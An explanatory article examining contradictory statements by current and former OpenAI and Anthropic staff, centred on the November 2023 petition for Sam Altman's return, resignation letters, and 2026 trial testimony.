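# When current and former employees of the same AI lab contradict each other

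## What counts as conflicting testimony from inside one AI lab?

OpenAI and Anthropic are two of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, makes Claude. Outsiders can use these products, but they cannot observe a safety review or be present when an executive hears a warning. To learn about such events, they depend on current and former employees, who often contradict each other. In November 2023, for example, nearly all of OpenAI's employees demanded the return of their chief executive, Sam Altman, whom the board had just dismissed. In May 2026, former colleagues of his testified in court that he had deceived people around him.

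Insider testimony is a public or sworn statement about a company by someone who works or worked there. Staff are "current" if the lab employs them when they make the statement and "former" if it no longer does. Neither term implies praise or criticism of the lab.

### The forms testimony takes

In a mass letter, many people sign one text. The best-known example is the petition of 20 November 2023, in which OpenAI staff threatened to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. By the next day at least 725 of about 770 employees had signed, according to Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023). Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduces the text, in which the signers wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join a new Microsoft subsidiary, then added that they would do so "imminently"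 if the board refused. By signing, employees committed themselves to the demand and, less firmly, to leaving, but they did not claim to have seen how Altman dealt with the board.

A mass letter also doesn't have to be about the signers' own employer. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,100 staff at several AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support a mechanism for slowing AI development. Vice presidents at Meta and Google supported the letter, according to WFTV's *Tech industry workers urge U.S. government to slow pace of A.I. development* (2026), so it is hard to read as a revolt against management.

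Someone who posts a public resignation statement has given up a job and signs alone. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling future superhuman systems, left in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He also made a narrower claim, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. The narrower claim commits him to more, because a colleague with the allocation records could show it to be wrong. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports a criticism of the whole industry by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026. He wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives".

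Some resignation posts contain no accusation. When Mrinank Sharma, who headed safeguards work at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026, he warned of "a whole series of interconnected crises", including AI. According to Northeast Herald's *‘World in peril’* (2026), commentators suggested that compromises on safety lay behind his exit. Counting Sharma as a witness against Anthropic therefore relies on their speculation.

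Current staff also post under their own names. Evan Hubinger, an alignment research lead at Anthropic (alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), answered Coxon in public: "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence, according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*. A post like this commits the author personally, and he still has to work with people who read it. By contrast, on 9 October 2026 OpenAI's research leaders defended the dismissal of three safety researchers in an official statement on the company's newsroom account. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* carries the full text. The statement tells readers more about the employer's position than about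 what any one of those leaders thinks.

Former staff have also gone to court without being parties to a case. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked a federal judge for permission to comment on a lawsuit that OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk had brought against the company. Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*, reported that they accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit roots. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* explains that their document was an amicus brief, which third parties file to offer a court information or a perspective. The signers answer to a judge for what they file, but nobody cross-examines them on it.

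Witnesses under oath face cross-examination, and they commit a crime if they knowingly lie about something that matters to the case. Musk's lawsuit reached trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said in recorded testimony that Altman was "creating chaos" and had at times deceived her and others, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Altman testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Two people can still swear to incompatible accounts, and one of them may be misremembering rather than lying.

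### Who defends and who criticises

It is tempting to treat current staff as the defence and former staff as the prosecution. All four combinations occur:

- Current staff defending: OpenAI's research leaders wrote in October 2026 that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.
- Current staff criticising: employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told the news site Axios in November 2026 that they feared their leaders would put profit before safety, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*.
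- Former staff criticising: David Robinson, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, attacked its culture in an essay that NewsRadio 1000 KTOK's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) covered.
- Former staff defending: Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, conceded at the Musk trial that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's own company, xAI, as TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* recounts.

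Campbell's remark is a weak example of a former employee defending the lab. She made it under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers and called it her "speculative opinion", and a lab can be safer than xAI without being safe. People who leave a lab on good terms have little reason to publish anything, so more of them may hold favourable views than say so in print.

Many statements also combine praise and criticism. Shaya Zarkesh quit Anthropic in the late summer of 2026 after almost two years there. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) praised the company for publishing valuable alignment research, bringing in external evaluators and delaying a major training run, but also judged that Anthropic's net effect on the world is hard to justify. A tally of supporters and critics would count Zarkesh as a critic and omit the praise.

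The same person can also move between categories. Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and a member of its board in 2023. He wrote the board a memo attributing to Altman a "consistent pattern of lying", helped to remove him, and within days signed the petition for his return. In 2026, by then a former employee, he testified that he had signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Fortune, 2026). The memo and the petition are both insider testimony, from the same man in the same month. Coxon is hard to classify for a different reason. He was already a former OpenAI employee when he announced his exit from Anthropic, and he criticised both companies.

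### Three kinds of conflict

Some conflicts are about a fact. If one engineer says the security team tested a model on 3 March, before its release, and another says no test took place, one of them is wrong, and a dated test log would show which. Murati's testimony contains a real conflict of this type. OpenAI had an internal deployment safety board that reviewed new models before release. Peters reports in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* that Murati swore Altman had falsely told her that the legal department had cleared one model to skip that review. What Altman told Murati and what the lawyers had decided are separate facts, and evidence on one does not settle the other.

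Other conflicts are about a judgement. Two researchers might agree that their company tested a model for eight weeks, but one calls that responsible and the other thinks a system so powerful needed a year. The company's records can't settle this, because the two agree on everything the records could contain. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported Coxon's complaint that AI companies are not acting responsibly, which is largely a judgement. A 2024 exchange was similar. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, had called the race to build ever more capable AI "reckless", and a spokesperson replied that OpenAI was proud of its safety record. People who differ over a judgement may also disagree about underlying facts, and it is worth looking for those disagreements before giving up on resolving the conflict.

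The third kind of conflict is only apparent. One employee says, "My manager has never blocked a safety report of mine," and another, who has a different manager, says, "Mine blocked two." They can both be telling the truth, even though a headline writer would present them as contradicting each other.

A single dispute can involve all of these. In October 2026 the press learned that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company accused them of violating its rules on sensitive information but gave no details. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it had dismissed him for how he communicated with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models. He added that talking to METR was his job. So far the two accounts are compatible, because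 an employee whose job is to talk to outside auditors can still tell them something that the rules forbid.

But Korbak also believes that OpenAI dismissed him for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). The research leaders deny this motive, which is a matter of fact, though hard to prove. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that Wang had accidentally opened a sensitive message in an executive's email, which she was authorised to access for recruiting, and had reported it within minutes. If that is right, how severe the consequences for her should be is still a matter of judgement.

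### Money, contracts and divided work

AI companies usually pay their staff partly in equity, which rises and falls in value with the company. While a company is private, its employees can't sell their shares on a stock exchange, so they wait for a tender offer, an arranged sale to investors. A statement that harms the company can therefore cost the speaker and their colleagues money. According to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (June 2024), OpenAI's commercial prospects in late 2023 meant that employees' equity would be worth millions of dollars.

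Leaving does not necessarily end this financial interest, since people often keep equity they have already earned. Once a lab is listed on a stock market, anyone can look up its share price. CoinGape's *Anthropic and OpenAI Employees Raise Safety Concerns Over Unreleased AI Models* reports that Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026.

Contracts limit speech more directly. A confidentiality agreement forbids people to reveal certain information, and a non-disparagement agreement forbids a departing employee to criticise the company, even with facts that are already public. In June 2024 eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, published a letter arguing that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about risk. By then OpenAI had said it was removing some of the more onerous terms from its agreements. Platformer noted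 that the group made few specific allegations. Kokotajlo, one of the group's organisers, made a single specific complaint to the New York Times, about a Microsoft release, and Microsoft denied it. Outsiders can't tell whether the group had little to say or wasn't free to say more.

Companies also withhold information. OpenAI's research leaders wrote in October 2026 that their investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the three researchers described, but they did not say what it was. Readers therefore have to judge between the two accounts without the evidence OpenAI relies on.

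Even a person who is free to speak has seen only part of the company. Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people at OpenAI had worked on the safety of AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work), and he estimated that about 16 remained by August 2024. Thirty people is about 4 percent of the roughly 770 employees OpenAI had in November 2023, and most of the others had no first-hand view of that work. The safety specialists also saw only part of what happened. Kokotajlo said that he had no access to what went on behind the scenes when the board lost power.

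### OpenAI's board in 2023

OpenAI's structure in 2023 further divided what people knew. A nonprofit controlled the for-profit company that employed the staff and sold the products. The nonprofit's directors owed their duty to its mission of developing AGI that "benefits all of humanity", not to shareholders. They could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion according to PYMNTS, had no vote on such a dismissal.

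Until 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board had six directors. Altman, Sutskever and the company's president, Greg Brockman, worked at OpenAI. Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley were not employees, so they count as neither current nor former staff, although they observed Altman more closely than most employees did. After Altman and Brockman left the board, the staff addressed the petition to the remaining four directors, as Milmo and Montgomery reported in the Guardian.

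The signers complained that the board had offered no evidence for its allegations and that the directors had told the leadership team that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". That position is at least intelligible for a board with a duty to a mission, but it alarmed several hundred people whose jobs and savings were in the company. Toner testified in 2026 that the directors had acted on a pattern in Altman's behaviour, including his honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than on any one event. Few staff could have observed such a pattern, but all of them lived through the board's handling of that weekend. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that OpenAI completed its conversion to a new for-profit structure in October 2025.

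### Main episodes, November 2023 to November 2026

| Date | Who spoke | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 November 2023 | Board | OpenAI's directors dismiss Altman | PYMNTS |
| 20 November 2023 | Current staff | OpenAI employees sign the petition for his return | Good Morning America |
| May 2024 | Former staff | Leike criticises OpenAI's priorities; Altman and Brockman reply | Axios |
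| June 2024 | Both | Thirteen people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish a letter on the right to voice concerns | Platformer |
| August 2024 | Former staff | Kokotajlo says nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff have left | Goldman |
| 11 April 2025 | Former staff | Twelve people ask to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit | Goldman |
| 9 February 2026 | Departing staff | Sharma resigns from Anthropic | Northeast Herald |
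| April–May 2026 | Both | Altman, Murati, Sutskever and others testify in Musk's lawsuit | Khaleej Times |
| July 2026 | Current staff | More than 1,100 employees of several labs call for a slower pace | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| 8 September 2026 | Departing staff | Coxon announces his resignation from Anthropic; Hubinger replies | Nolan |
| 1 October 2026 | Company | News breaks that OpenAI has dismissed three safety researchers | Forlini |
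| Early October 2026 | Former staff | Robinson criticises OpenAI's safety culture | NewsRadio 1000 KTOK |
| 8–9 October 2026 | Both | The dismissed researchers publish a letter; OpenAI's research leaders answer | Financial Express |
| 24 November 2026 | Current staff | Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic voice alarm about unreleased models | IBTimes UK |
| 26 November 2026 | Former staff | Zarkesh publishes the letter to former colleagues at Anthropic | Zarkesh |

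## What did the November 2023 OpenAI petition show about staff opinion?

Nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed the petition, asking for Altman's return but not saying that he was honest. With so many signers, it is natural to read the petition as a vote of confidence in him, and Bret Taylor, who became chair of OpenAI's board after the crisis, has used it in roughly that way to answer the accusation that Altman lied. Some signers have since explained under oath why they asked for his return.

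### From the dismissal to 747 signatures

When the directors dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, they announced that a review had found him "not consistently candid in his communications" with the board. They said this was hindering their work but gave no example, and OpenAI declined to answer questions about it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Company that created ChatGPT is thrown into turmoil*. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company in protest. Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, two leading researchers on GPT-4, resigned as well, the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis reported. By Saturday night most of the staff had publicly declared their support for Altman and Brockman, including Murati, whom the directors had made interim chief executive on Friday.

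On Sunday night Murati told a board member that she planned to bring Altman and Brockman back, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. The directors instead replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then announced that it was hiring both men to run a new AI unit.

The petition began to circulate on Monday. Its signers demanded that every director resign and that the board appoint two new lead independent directors and reinstate Altman and Brockman. In the text that Neowin reproduced, they suggested Taylor, a technology executive, and Will Hurd, a former US congressman, for the two new seats. They also wrote that Microsoft had promised a job to every OpenAI employee who wanted one.

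Much of the letter is a complaint about the directors' conduct over the weekend. The signers wrote that OpenAI's leadership team had worked with the board "around the clock" and had advised the directors to resign for the sake of stability. Instead, they said, the directors had replaced Murati against the company's interests. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* quotes this passage at length. The signers also complained about the missing evidence and the remark that destroying the company could be "consistent with the mission".

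Employees signed the petition quickly. Early on Monday the journalist Kara Swisher posted a count of 505, and by the afternoon more than 700 people had signed, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*. Vance, Ludlow and Savov's *OpenAI staff threaten to quit in favor of Microsoft* gave an intermediate figure of about 600. By the end of the day 747 of 770 employees, or 97 percent, had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, citing people with direct knowledge of the matter.

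The Associated Press could not independently confirm that every signature came from an employee, but a company spokesperson confirmed that the board had received the letter, and no later account puts the number of signatories much lower. Twenty-three people were missing from the final list. Some may have refused to sign, and others may have been on holiday or asleep in another time zone.

The signers included Murati, who had run the company for most of the weekend, and Sutskever, one of the four directors the letter was addressed to. By signing, Sutskever was calling for his own resignation. He wrote the same day that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. People familiar with the situation told the Financial Times, whose report The Irish Times carried, that staff had increasingly pressured him over the weekend to change sides.

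The remaining directors at first held out and were willing to test whether the staff would really leave, but within two days they had agreed to Altman's return. Taylor became chair of a new board, Toner and McCauley left, and D'Angelo kept his seat. The signers therefore got their chief executive back, but not everything else they had demanded. Altman did not immediately regain his place on the board.

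Another letter to the board, dated 21 November, appeared online that week. Its anonymous writers described themselves as former OpenAI employees. They accused Altman and Brockman of a pattern of deceit and manipulation, and said they had kept silent for fear of repercussions. They also claimed that OpenAI had lost about half its staff between January 2018 and July 2020, and that it had pushed many of them out to ease its move to a for-profit model. They believed the remaining employees were loyal partly from fear and partly because they hoped to make money from their profit participation units, OpenAI's form of employee equity.

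No one has verified who wrote this letter or how many people did. A single person who had never worked at OpenAI could have written it. Former executives later made some similar claims under oath, but this does little to authenticate the letter, since anyone who had read the board's announcement on Friday could have accused Altman of dishonesty on Tuesday. Personnel records could confirm or refute the claim about turnover, but even a correct figure would not show why people left. It would be a mistake to set this letter against the petition as if it were the considered view of OpenAI's former staff.

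### Good-faith reasons to sign

By that Monday morning, an engineer at OpenAI would have read one sentence about Altman's candour and no details. The company had had three chief executives since Friday, and the second, whom the directors chose, wanted Altman back. One of the directors who voted to dismiss him said he regretted it. The engineer could conclude that the directors were doing their job badly without having any opinion about Altman's honesty. She might also wonder how they would treat her, if they could dismiss a chief executive without giving an example of what he did.

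Shear came to a similar conclusion about the process. The directors had just appointed him, yet he wrote on his first day that they had handled Altman's removal and the communications around it "very badly", and he promised to hire an independent investigator. His criticism is better evidence of a botched dismissal than the same complaint from Altman's friends, because he had no obvious reason to flatter the signers. Shear also wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any "specific disagreement on safety", which gave employees who read it less reason to think they were choosing between Altman and safety.

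Many staff also felt loyal to Altman and to one another. Before the letter came out, dozens had posted the same sentence, that OpenAI "is nothing without its people", and Altman had answered several with hearts. Noam Brown, a research scientist who signed, wrote that everyone at the company was united and that without Altman and Brockman there would be "no OpenAI left to govern".

Outsiders also thought the danger was real, although Brown's warning sounds like a negotiating line. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the company would be "a shell of what it once was" if the people behind its products left. Customers had begun asking competitors such as Anthropic and Cohere about alternatives, and an investor said that rivals were "crawling all over" OpenAI's staff.

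This fear was somewhat circular, because the main threat to OpenAI's survival that Monday was that its employees would leave, as the signers were threatening to do. Together, the signers could have removed much of the danger by promising to stay, but no individual could do this alone. An engineer who expected 600 colleagues to follow Altman could not prevent a collapse by staying, so it made sense for her to support whatever seemed most likely to prevent it.

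Signing the petition was compatible with caring about OpenAI's mission. According to Fortune (2023), employees and investors alike had signed an undertaking that the company's founding charter always comes first, so a director could fairly ask why the signers were so shocked to hear that the mission might outrank the company. But the signers accused the directors of undermining the mission, and this is a coherent complaint. Someone could believe that powerful AI is coming anyway, and that it will go better if an organisation with OpenAI's charter builds it. Even if mistaken, that person would have reason to be alarmed for the mission's sake if OpenAI's researchers were about to move to Microsoft, which has no such charter.

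### The share sale and the threat to leave

The staff also had a lot of money at stake. Investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital were due to buy their shares in a tender offer that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The offer was to close at the beginning of December, and Thrive had not yet wired the money. Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, judged that the deal was "as good as dead" unless Altman came back. A person familiar with Thrive's plans told Bloomberg only that his absence could jeopardise it.

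For many employees this would have been the largest payment of their lives. In *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft*, Sohail summarised Business Insider reporting that put base salaries at about $300,000 and up, and a typical equity package at $2 million over four years. The equity was therefore worth more than four years of base pay at the low end of that range. Its value had also become very uncertain. In the week before the dismissal, sellers were offering blocks of OpenAI shares at prices that implied a valuation above $100 billion. By the weekend that market had disappeared, and some investors were considering writing their holdings down to zero. According to the South China Morning Post, the possible write-down seemed designed to pressure the board to resign and bring Altman back.

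The signers may still have been sincere, since a person can want a share sale to go ahead and also think that the directors behaved badly. But the money gave employees who distrusted Altman the same reason to sign as those who admired him. One of Business Insider's anonymous sources said that Altman was not the best chief executive but that millions of dollars were at stake.

Shontell also wrote that, as she understood it, one of the venture capital firms had helped draft the petition. She did not say how she knew. If she was right, investors helped choose the demands, and the exact wording may not be the staff's own. But people often sign texts that someone else wrote, and the employees could see what they were asking for.

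Several current and former employees told Business Insider that the threat to leave was a bluff. One, who considered Microsoft the slowest of the big technology companies, said that nobody wanted to work there. Microsoft had agreed only verbally to match their pay, and one employee doubted that it would compensate people for the OpenAI equity they would lose. But the staff had other places to go. *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) described how Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, was competing with Microsoft for them. Benioff publicly offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned.

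If the threat was a bluff, the signatures are weaker evidence of how strongly staff felt. An employee who writes that she "may choose to resign" shows much less commitment than one who actually gives up $2 million for her boss. But people don't normally bluff to bring about an outcome they oppose, so the wish for Altman's return may still have been sincere and widespread, even if most of the staff would not have given up much for it.

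### Toner's explanation

Some employees also told Business Insider that they felt pressure to sign. Sohail's summary does not include how many did or who pressured them. According to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports after the dismissal that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup". McCauley did not hear these calls herself. If they took place, they would show that Altman was campaigning for his job, which is unsurprising and well short of coercion.

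In May 2024, on the podcast The TED AI Show, Toner gave her own explanation of why most of the staff had supported Altman. Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* carries the transcript. She said that from early on, people inside the company were told that either Altman would return at once, with no accountability and a new board of his own choosing, or the company would be destroyed. She pointed out that the eventual settlement was neither of these. She argued that people believed this false choice and so fell in line, some because of the coming tender offer and others because they loved their team or cared about their work.

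She then said she thought journalists had neglected "how scared people are to go against Sam". By her account, some employees had experienced or seen Altman's retaliation against critics. When their colleagues started calling for his return, these employees found it very hard to object, because he might stay in power and make their lives miserable.

Toner is not a neutral observer, because she voted to dismiss Altman. The petition embarrassed the board, so she had a strong reason to look for an explanation that didn't reflect badly on it. She didn't name any frightened employees or estimate how many there were. The directors also bear some responsibility for the false choice, because they could have told staff about a third option that weekend and given them some evidence, but did neither.

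Her point about fear does not depend entirely on her word, however. Signing the public list was the safer course even for an employee who disliked Altman. If Altman returned, he or his allies could see whose names were missing. If he stayed away, the directors could hardly punish 700 people whom they badly needed to keep. This is true even if Altman never retaliated against anyone, since the employee only had to think that he might. Refusing to sign also became more conspicuous as the list grew, because the number of people who had not signed fell from 265, when the count stood at 505, to 23.

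### What three signers have said under oath

Testimony from the 2026 Musk trial is better evidence of individual motives than guesses about incentives. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI during the crisis, told the court that she had signed the petition to keep the staff from ending up at Microsoft, not to support Altman.

Although the signers were threatening to go to Microsoft, this makes sense as a bet that the threat would work. If the directors gave in, nobody would have to leave, and the researchers would remain in an organisation whose nonprofit parent had at least some power over it. Campbell's other testimony fits this reading. Although she had signed the demand for the directors' resignation, she said that once Altman was back, she worried that the new directors did not have "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones, Piedmont Exedra reported.

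Murati testified that Altman told people contradictory things, pitted executives against one another and undermined her in her job. But she also testified that she had wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification of the dismissal. Her reason, according to Khaleej Times, was that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". She testified that after his return Altman kept putting off important decisions and telling different people what he thought they wanted to hear, according to Antena 3's *Dezvăluiri din interiorul OpenAI în procesul lui Elon Musk cu Sam Altman*, a Romanian report that credits Forbes.

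According to the same report, Murati feared that OpenAI's researchers would scatter to rival labs, especially Google DeepMind and Musk's xAI. A key part of her plan to hold the company together was to rally them around OpenAI's large partners, including Microsoft. Campbell backed the same petition as Murati, but she thought the team must not end up at Microsoft.

Like Murati, Sutskever explained his signature by saying that he wanted to save the company. According to Fortune, he also confirmed that his memo to the board had described Altman's behaviour as causing a loss of trust and productivity. The staff complained that the board had given them no evidence, even though Sutskever, who signed the petition with them, had written a memo of evidence for the board. The complaint was still fair, because the directors had not shown the memo to the staff they were asking to accept their decision.

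There are some reasons to doubt these accounts. All three witnesses had left OpenAI by the time they testified, and Murati had founded a competing company. Musk's lawyers called Campbell because they expected her evidence to help him. Over two and a half years, people can also revise their memory of why they did something, especially if they come to regret it. But Murati also testified that she had wanted Altman to stay, which a rival who only wanted to damage him would have had no reason to add.

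Three signers out of 747 are not a representative sample, so their testimony does not show that most of the staff privately distrusted Altman. Many employees had probably never dealt with him closely enough to distrust him. The testimony does show that signing the petition did not necessarily mean trusting him, because two signers who had worked closely with him for years have sworn that he was dishonest.

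### Were the signers hiding their real views?

Toner described what the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification, which he defined in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) as misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. In his account, a person choosing what to say in public weighs how the statement will affect the outcome, how other people will treat her for making it, and how much she values speaking her mind. In a large group, one person's statement barely affects the outcome, so she conforms if the social reward is greater than the discomfort of pretending. Her statement then adds to the pressure on everybody else.

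This fits a late signer at OpenAI quite well. By Monday afternoon, more than 700 people had signed, so one more name could have almost no effect on the board, though it could still benefit the signer.

But Kuran's concept is easy to apply too widely. The signers were stating that they wanted Altman back and the directors gone, not that they trusted him. An employee who distrusted Altman but thought his return was better than the collapse of the company could sign sincerely while keeping her low opinion of him to herself. By their own accounts, Campbell, Murati and Sutskever were all in this position, and none of them falsified a preference.

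A real case of preference falsification would be an employee who wanted Altman to stay away, even after considering the risk to the company, but signed because she feared the consequences of not signing. The frightened employees in Toner's account and those who told Business Insider about pressure may include such people, but neither source gives a clear example. Employees could feel pressure to sign without opposing the petition.

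A secret ballot held on the same day would have shown what staff privately thought. Later criticism is weaker evidence. Some OpenAI employees criticised the company after 2023, once they had left and had less to fear from it, as we would expect from Kuran's theory. But their views may also have changed with circumstances. Campbell testified that OpenAI broke up its safety teams in 2024, and someone who turned against Altman after that may have sincerely supported him in November 2023.

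### Could the petition have been a cascade?

Kuran's theory is about why one person might conform. The sociologist Mark Granovetter's earlier paper, *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), describes how such decisions add up. In his model, a person's threshold is the number of others who must act before she does. Someone with a threshold of 0 acts without waiting for anyone, and someone with a threshold of 50 waits until 50 others have acted.

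Granovetter's best-known example is a crowd of 100 people who might start a riot. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99 with one person at each number. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. The person with threshold 2 then joins them, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

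If the person whose threshold was 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, the instigator still breaks a window, but nobody joins in. Two people are waiting for a second rioter, and everyone else is waiting for more than that. The riot ends with one participant, although the average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. A reporter who saw only the results would describe the first crowd as a mob and the second as law-abiding citizens with one vandal among them, even though the two crowds are almost identical in their willingness to riot.

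Granovetter showed that the lesson also holds for crowds whose thresholds are more realistic than this neat row. In a crowd of 100 whose thresholds follow a bell curve around an average of 25 people, the process stops at about 6 participants if the standard deviation, which measures how widely the thresholds are spread, is just under 12.2. If the standard deviation is slightly larger, nearly everybody joins in.

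Several features of the petition fit this model. Employees were passing the letter around and could follow the count during the day. Signing also became less risky as others joined, because a lone employee who threatened to resign over Altman might have lost her job, but the directors could not replace 700 people. Brockman, Pachocki and Sidor were obvious instigators, since they had resigned before there was a letter to sign. And the count rose as one would expect if signatures were prompting more signatures.

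The count would also have risen this way if nobody had influenced anybody else. Suppose that 747 people were already furious with the board on Monday morning, and that each signed as soon as a colleague forwarded the letter. Reaching them all would take a few hours, and the reported totals would still climb from 505 to 747. The published counts begin at around 500, so they leave out the early part of the process, where Granovetter's model makes its most distinctive predictions.

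Some evidence also suggests that thresholds at OpenAI were low from the start. If SemiAnalysis was right, most employees had publicly declared their support by Saturday night, about a day and a half before the petition circulated. Those declarations could themselves have been a cascade, but employees may have felt less pressure to post a heart than to sign the petition late on Monday.

Granovetter's model also leaves out some things that mattered at OpenAI. Its rioters respond only to how many others have acted, and in the basic version each person counts equally. But it surely mattered to employees who had signed. When Murati and Sutskever added their names, employees learned that the interim chief executive and one of the rebel directors now wanted Altman back. They could reasonably take this as information about who was right, as well as safety in numbers. Employees whose own managers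 had signed might have felt more direct pressure. The petition also had organisers who rang people up and a prepared text for them to agree to, which riots don't usually have.

Several hundred employees probably wanted Altman back and would have signed in almost any circumstances. Others, some of whom may have had doubts, probably signed because so many colleagues had. So the difference between 80 percent and 97 percent is much weaker evidence of staff opinion than it looks, because the last people to sign were the ones for whom refusing had become most awkward. A timestamped list of signatures, broken down by team, would show whether people tended to sign soon after their managers or close colleagues did.

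### Taylor's "over 95% of employees"

In May 2024, Taylor cited the petition after The TED AI Show asked OpenAI to respond to Toner's interview. In a statement that the host read out, he said he was disappointed to see Toner revisit the matter and pointed to the conclusions of a review by an outside law firm. He added that "over 95% of employees, including senior leadership" had asked for Altman's reinstatement and the old board's resignation.

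This describes the petition accurately, if slightly understated, since the reported total was 97 percent. It is less clear why the petition belonged in a reply to Toner, who had made specific allegations. She said that the directors learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Transformer pointed out that Taylor addressed none of these claims, and the petition doesn't address them either. An employee who tested products or ran the payroll had no way of knowing what Altman had told the directors about the fund.

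The phrase about senior leadership weakens the point. Senior leaders do know more than ordinary staff, but the two most prominent leaders to sign, Murati and Sutskever, have given some of the most damaging evidence about Altman's candour. Toner said in the same interview that two executives had brought the board screenshots and documents about Altman's conduct before the dismissal, and had since tried to play down what they said. Taylor also had a stake in how the petition was interpreted, because the signers had proposed him by name as a director and he owed his position to the settlement that followed.

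The evidence would have supported him if he had claimed only that the staff wanted Altman back. If no more than half of the 770 employees (385) sincerely wanted Altman to return, then at least 362 of the 747 signatures, or nearly half, were insincere. Toner's account of fear and the anonymous reports of pressure give some reason to discount the total, but not by nearly that much. The petition is also good evidence that the staff had lost confidence in the directors, who had refused to explain themselves.

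The signers did not take a position on whether Altman had been candid with the board or whether OpenAI was careful enough with its models. An employee who thought the company was moving recklessly could sign in the hope of keeping its safety researchers together, as Campbell did, while a colleague who found the safety reviews tiresome could sign to get back to shipping products.

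## What do current staff say when a colleague leaves in protest?

When a colleague resigns in protest, current staff have no common text to accept or refuse, as OpenAI's employees did with the petition, so each remaining employee decides whether to respond and how much to concede. Some have defended their employer, and others have accepted part of the criticism. In September 2026, several Anthropic researchers went further and openly agreed with a colleague who had just quit.

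### Leike's resignation and the reply from Altman and Brockman

When Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months. He thought the company should put far more effort into preparing for its next models, including work on security, monitoring and societal impact. He had led the "superalignment" team with Sutskever, who left the same week. The team then disbanded, and OpenAI said it was redistributing the work across the company, Axios reported.

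Altman and Brockman replied jointly that Saturday. They wrote that making a new technology safe for the first time "isn't easy" and that OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work to match each new model. They also denied that products came first. They said they did not yet know when coming models would reach the company's safety bar and would accept delays if necessary.

In the passages Axios quoted, they neither confirmed nor denied Leike's claim that the team had been short of computing power. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of the team, supported Leike on this point. According to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner said OpenAI had broken a commitment to give the team 20 percent of the company's computing power.

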